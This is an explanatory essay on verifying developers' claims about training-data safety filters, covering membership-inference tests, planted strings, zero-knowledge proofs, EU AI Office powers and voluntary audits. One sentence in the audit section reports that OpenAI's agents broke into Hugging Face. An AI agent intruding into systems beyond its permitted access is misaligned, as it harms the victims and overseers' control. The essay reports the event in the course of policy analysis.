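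A small charity could use a simpler version, sending the developer a few hundred clinic pages and asking how many the filter would keep. To make this less useful to spammers, the developer could limit the number of requests and report only totals.

### Testing the finished model

Tests of a model's knowledge can cast doubt on a claim about a filter. If a developer claims to have removed detailed writing about dangerous viruses and the model correctly answers hard questions on the subject without a search tool, the filter probably missed something. But the model may have pieced the answers together from harmless text, and a wrong answer may be a result of post-training rather than filtering.

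Other tests check whether a model was trained on particular texts. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) have a model predict words from a document, with and without similar passages in the prompt. The passages tend to help with text that is new to the model but interfere with text it has memorised. On 11 open models with known training data, the test distinguished collections the models were trained on from those they weren't with an average score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It needs only the model's answers, but Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory. The test also works best on whole collections, so it might show that a medical archive was in the training data but probably not that a filter had removed 12% of clinic pages.

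Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that most tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text can't prove that it was. To know how often a test wrongly gives a positive result, a researcher would need to run it on the same model trained without the text, and nobody outside the company can make that model. Zhang and colleagues recommend sounder methods, such as inserting random strings into a text before publishing it. If a model later assigns those strings a higher probability than similar unpublished strings, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

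Someone could catch a filter's misses by planting strings on pages that a developer claims to exclude and testing whether the next model can reproduce them. A negative result would prove very little, since models don't memorise most of their training data.

### Cryptographic evidence

Cryptography could let a developer prove facts about its training data without showing the data to anyone. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the dataset that would no longer match if the data changed. It can then answer questions with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, called ZkAudit. The developer proves that training on the committed data produced the model, and auditors can later request calculations on that data, which could include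 a count of the pages that mention chlamydia.

Proving how a large model was trained still takes far too long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of an efficient kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the ratio were the same for pre-training, proving a 30-day run would take about 82 years on the same hardware.

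*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower proof that avoids this burden. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. The main calculations take about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof would stop a developer from swapping in a better model for an audit, but it reveals nothing about what the model was trained on.

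Methods that need less computing check only part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over its data, code and saved versions of the model. A verifier then looks for signs that each version had just learned the data claimed for it. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing required, but they are almost certain to miss a change to a few items. This is a serious weakness when checking safety filters, which may remove only about 1% of pages, because a developer that secretly skipped one would add only that much undeclared data.

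*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most promising method for checking filters. Its software records a fingerprint of the model and the data at every training step and reruns about 1% of the steps to catch cheating. A verifier can then check whether a particular text was used. The software slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%, and in tests it reliably caught both added and missing data. However, commercial models are much larger, and the practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program.

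A proof of this kind can't show that a filter is sensible. A developer could prove that no page in its training data scored above 0.7 on its pornography classifier, even if the classifier gave most clinic pages 0.9. Someone would still have to read the pages to find that mistake.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has had the power to check developers' documents since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that it can demand information, evaluate a model and ask for access to source code. The Commission can fine developers that ignore a request or give misleading answers. Because the AI Act requires developers to document their filtering for regulators, the AI Office could ask how a pornography filter worked. It is less clear whether it could demand samples of the removed pages, because its powers are for checking compliance with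 the Act, and the Act doesn't tell developers how to treat lawful pages.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients, some of which hadn't published a training summary. Filters for lawful content don't seem to be an early priority.

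The office is also significantly under-resourced, according to Christoph, who cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission says it will try informal "technical compliance dialogues" first and use its formal powers if those aren't enough. These dialogues may improve a developer's documents, but customers won't necessarily see the result.

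Customers and employees can help the office find problems. The office has opened a confidential reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models and another for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The company building the sexual-health chatbot could complain if a developer hid a known weakness from it. An engineer who had seen the removed pages would be even more useful, because outsiders have few ways to discover that a statement about those pages is false.

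### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They include most of the large developers whose filtering statements are vague, but not DeepSeek. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). It is also unclear whether "safety controls" will include filters for training data.

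The accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The criticism is sound, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

Outside scrutiny can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Auditors checking a filter on those terms might confirm that it existed without finding out what it did to clinic pages.

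### Whether private checks are enough

Developers could argue that the public doesn't need the details if a regulator or auditor has verified their full records. This argument has considerable merit. Few customers read documentation, experts can interpret a classifier better than a charity can, and verified claims are more reliable than unverified ones. Investors similarly rely on audited accounts without seeing every invoice.

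A financial auditor checks figures that the company publishes, so investors can see the accounts themselves. An auditor who approved only the sentence "our finances are healthy" would be of little help to them. In the same way, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer "filtered for safety" without telling the chatbot company anything it needs to know. The auditor may not know that the chatbot company exists, and so can't judge which gaps matter to that company. No auditor can certify that a definition of "harmful" is right, because that is a value choice on which the school and the charity reasonably disagree.

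Developers may withhold word lists, exact thresholds and removed pages if someone checks them privately. They should still publish their definition of what they filter, the known gaps on lawful subjects and the effect on the model, because customers themselves act on this information.

The auditor's instructions matter as much as its access. The hypothetical developer truthfully reported that 98% of the pages its filter removed were pornographic, but did not mention that most of the rest came from clinics. An auditor who was asked only whether the figure was accurate would approve it, but one who was asked whether the sentence left out anything customers needed to know would have to mention the clinic pages.
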